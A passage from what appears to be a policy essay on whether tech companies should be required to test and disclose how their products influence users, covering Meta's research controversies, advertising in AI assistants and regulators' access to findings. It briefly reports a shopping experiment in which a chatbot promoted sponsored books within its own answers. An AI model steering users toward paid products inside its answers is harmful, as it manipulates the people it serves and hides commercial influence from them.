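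The comparison is imperfect because neither penalty was solely for publishing or withholding research. People condemned the emotion experiment for manipulating users without their consent. The states sued Meta over the design of its products, its collection of children's data and its public statements about safety. They had no general law requiring it to publish research.

The settlement doesn't clearly reverse the incentive either. Washington DC's attorney general, quoted by News From The States, accused Meta of calling its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". Companies might learn from this not to contradict their own researchers in public, and the settlement does forbid Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features. But they might also decide to do less research, since that would leave their opponents less to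 quote. Large penalties imposed afterwards can therefore discourage testing as well as secrecy, which strengthens the case for legally requiring companies both to test and to disclose what they find.

### Advertising in AI assistants

Outsiders can test AI companies' products more easily than they could test Facebook's, because they can experiment with a chatbot directly but needed Facebook's help to rearrange its feed. AI companies are most like Facebook when the question is how an assistant affects people over months of ordinary use, because the company is best placed to study that.

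Advertising gives companies a stronger reason to study that. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the advertisements they see on its platforms, though not in every country. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

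The separation OpenAI promises between advertisements and answers is important. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment promoted sponsored books in its own answers, and an advertisement beside an unbiased answer should have less influence than that. Outsiders can partly check the promise by asking the same questions on accounts with and without advertising and comparing the answers. They can't easily check whether the company adjusts an assistant's tone or suggestions in ways that increase purchases over several weeks.

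If a company ran such a study and disliked the result, the public might learn of it only from an employee, as happened with Haugen's documents. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and they are not known to have involved persuasion research.

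Regulators could obtain companies' findings about their influence on users without waiting for a leak. Advertisers want proof that their money changes what people buy, so a company that sells advertising in an assistant will probably measure its influence and show them the favourable results, much as Facebook's staff prepared their analysis of teenagers for a bank. A regulator could require the company to hand over whatever it tells advertisers about its influence on users, along with any related test results it withheld from them.
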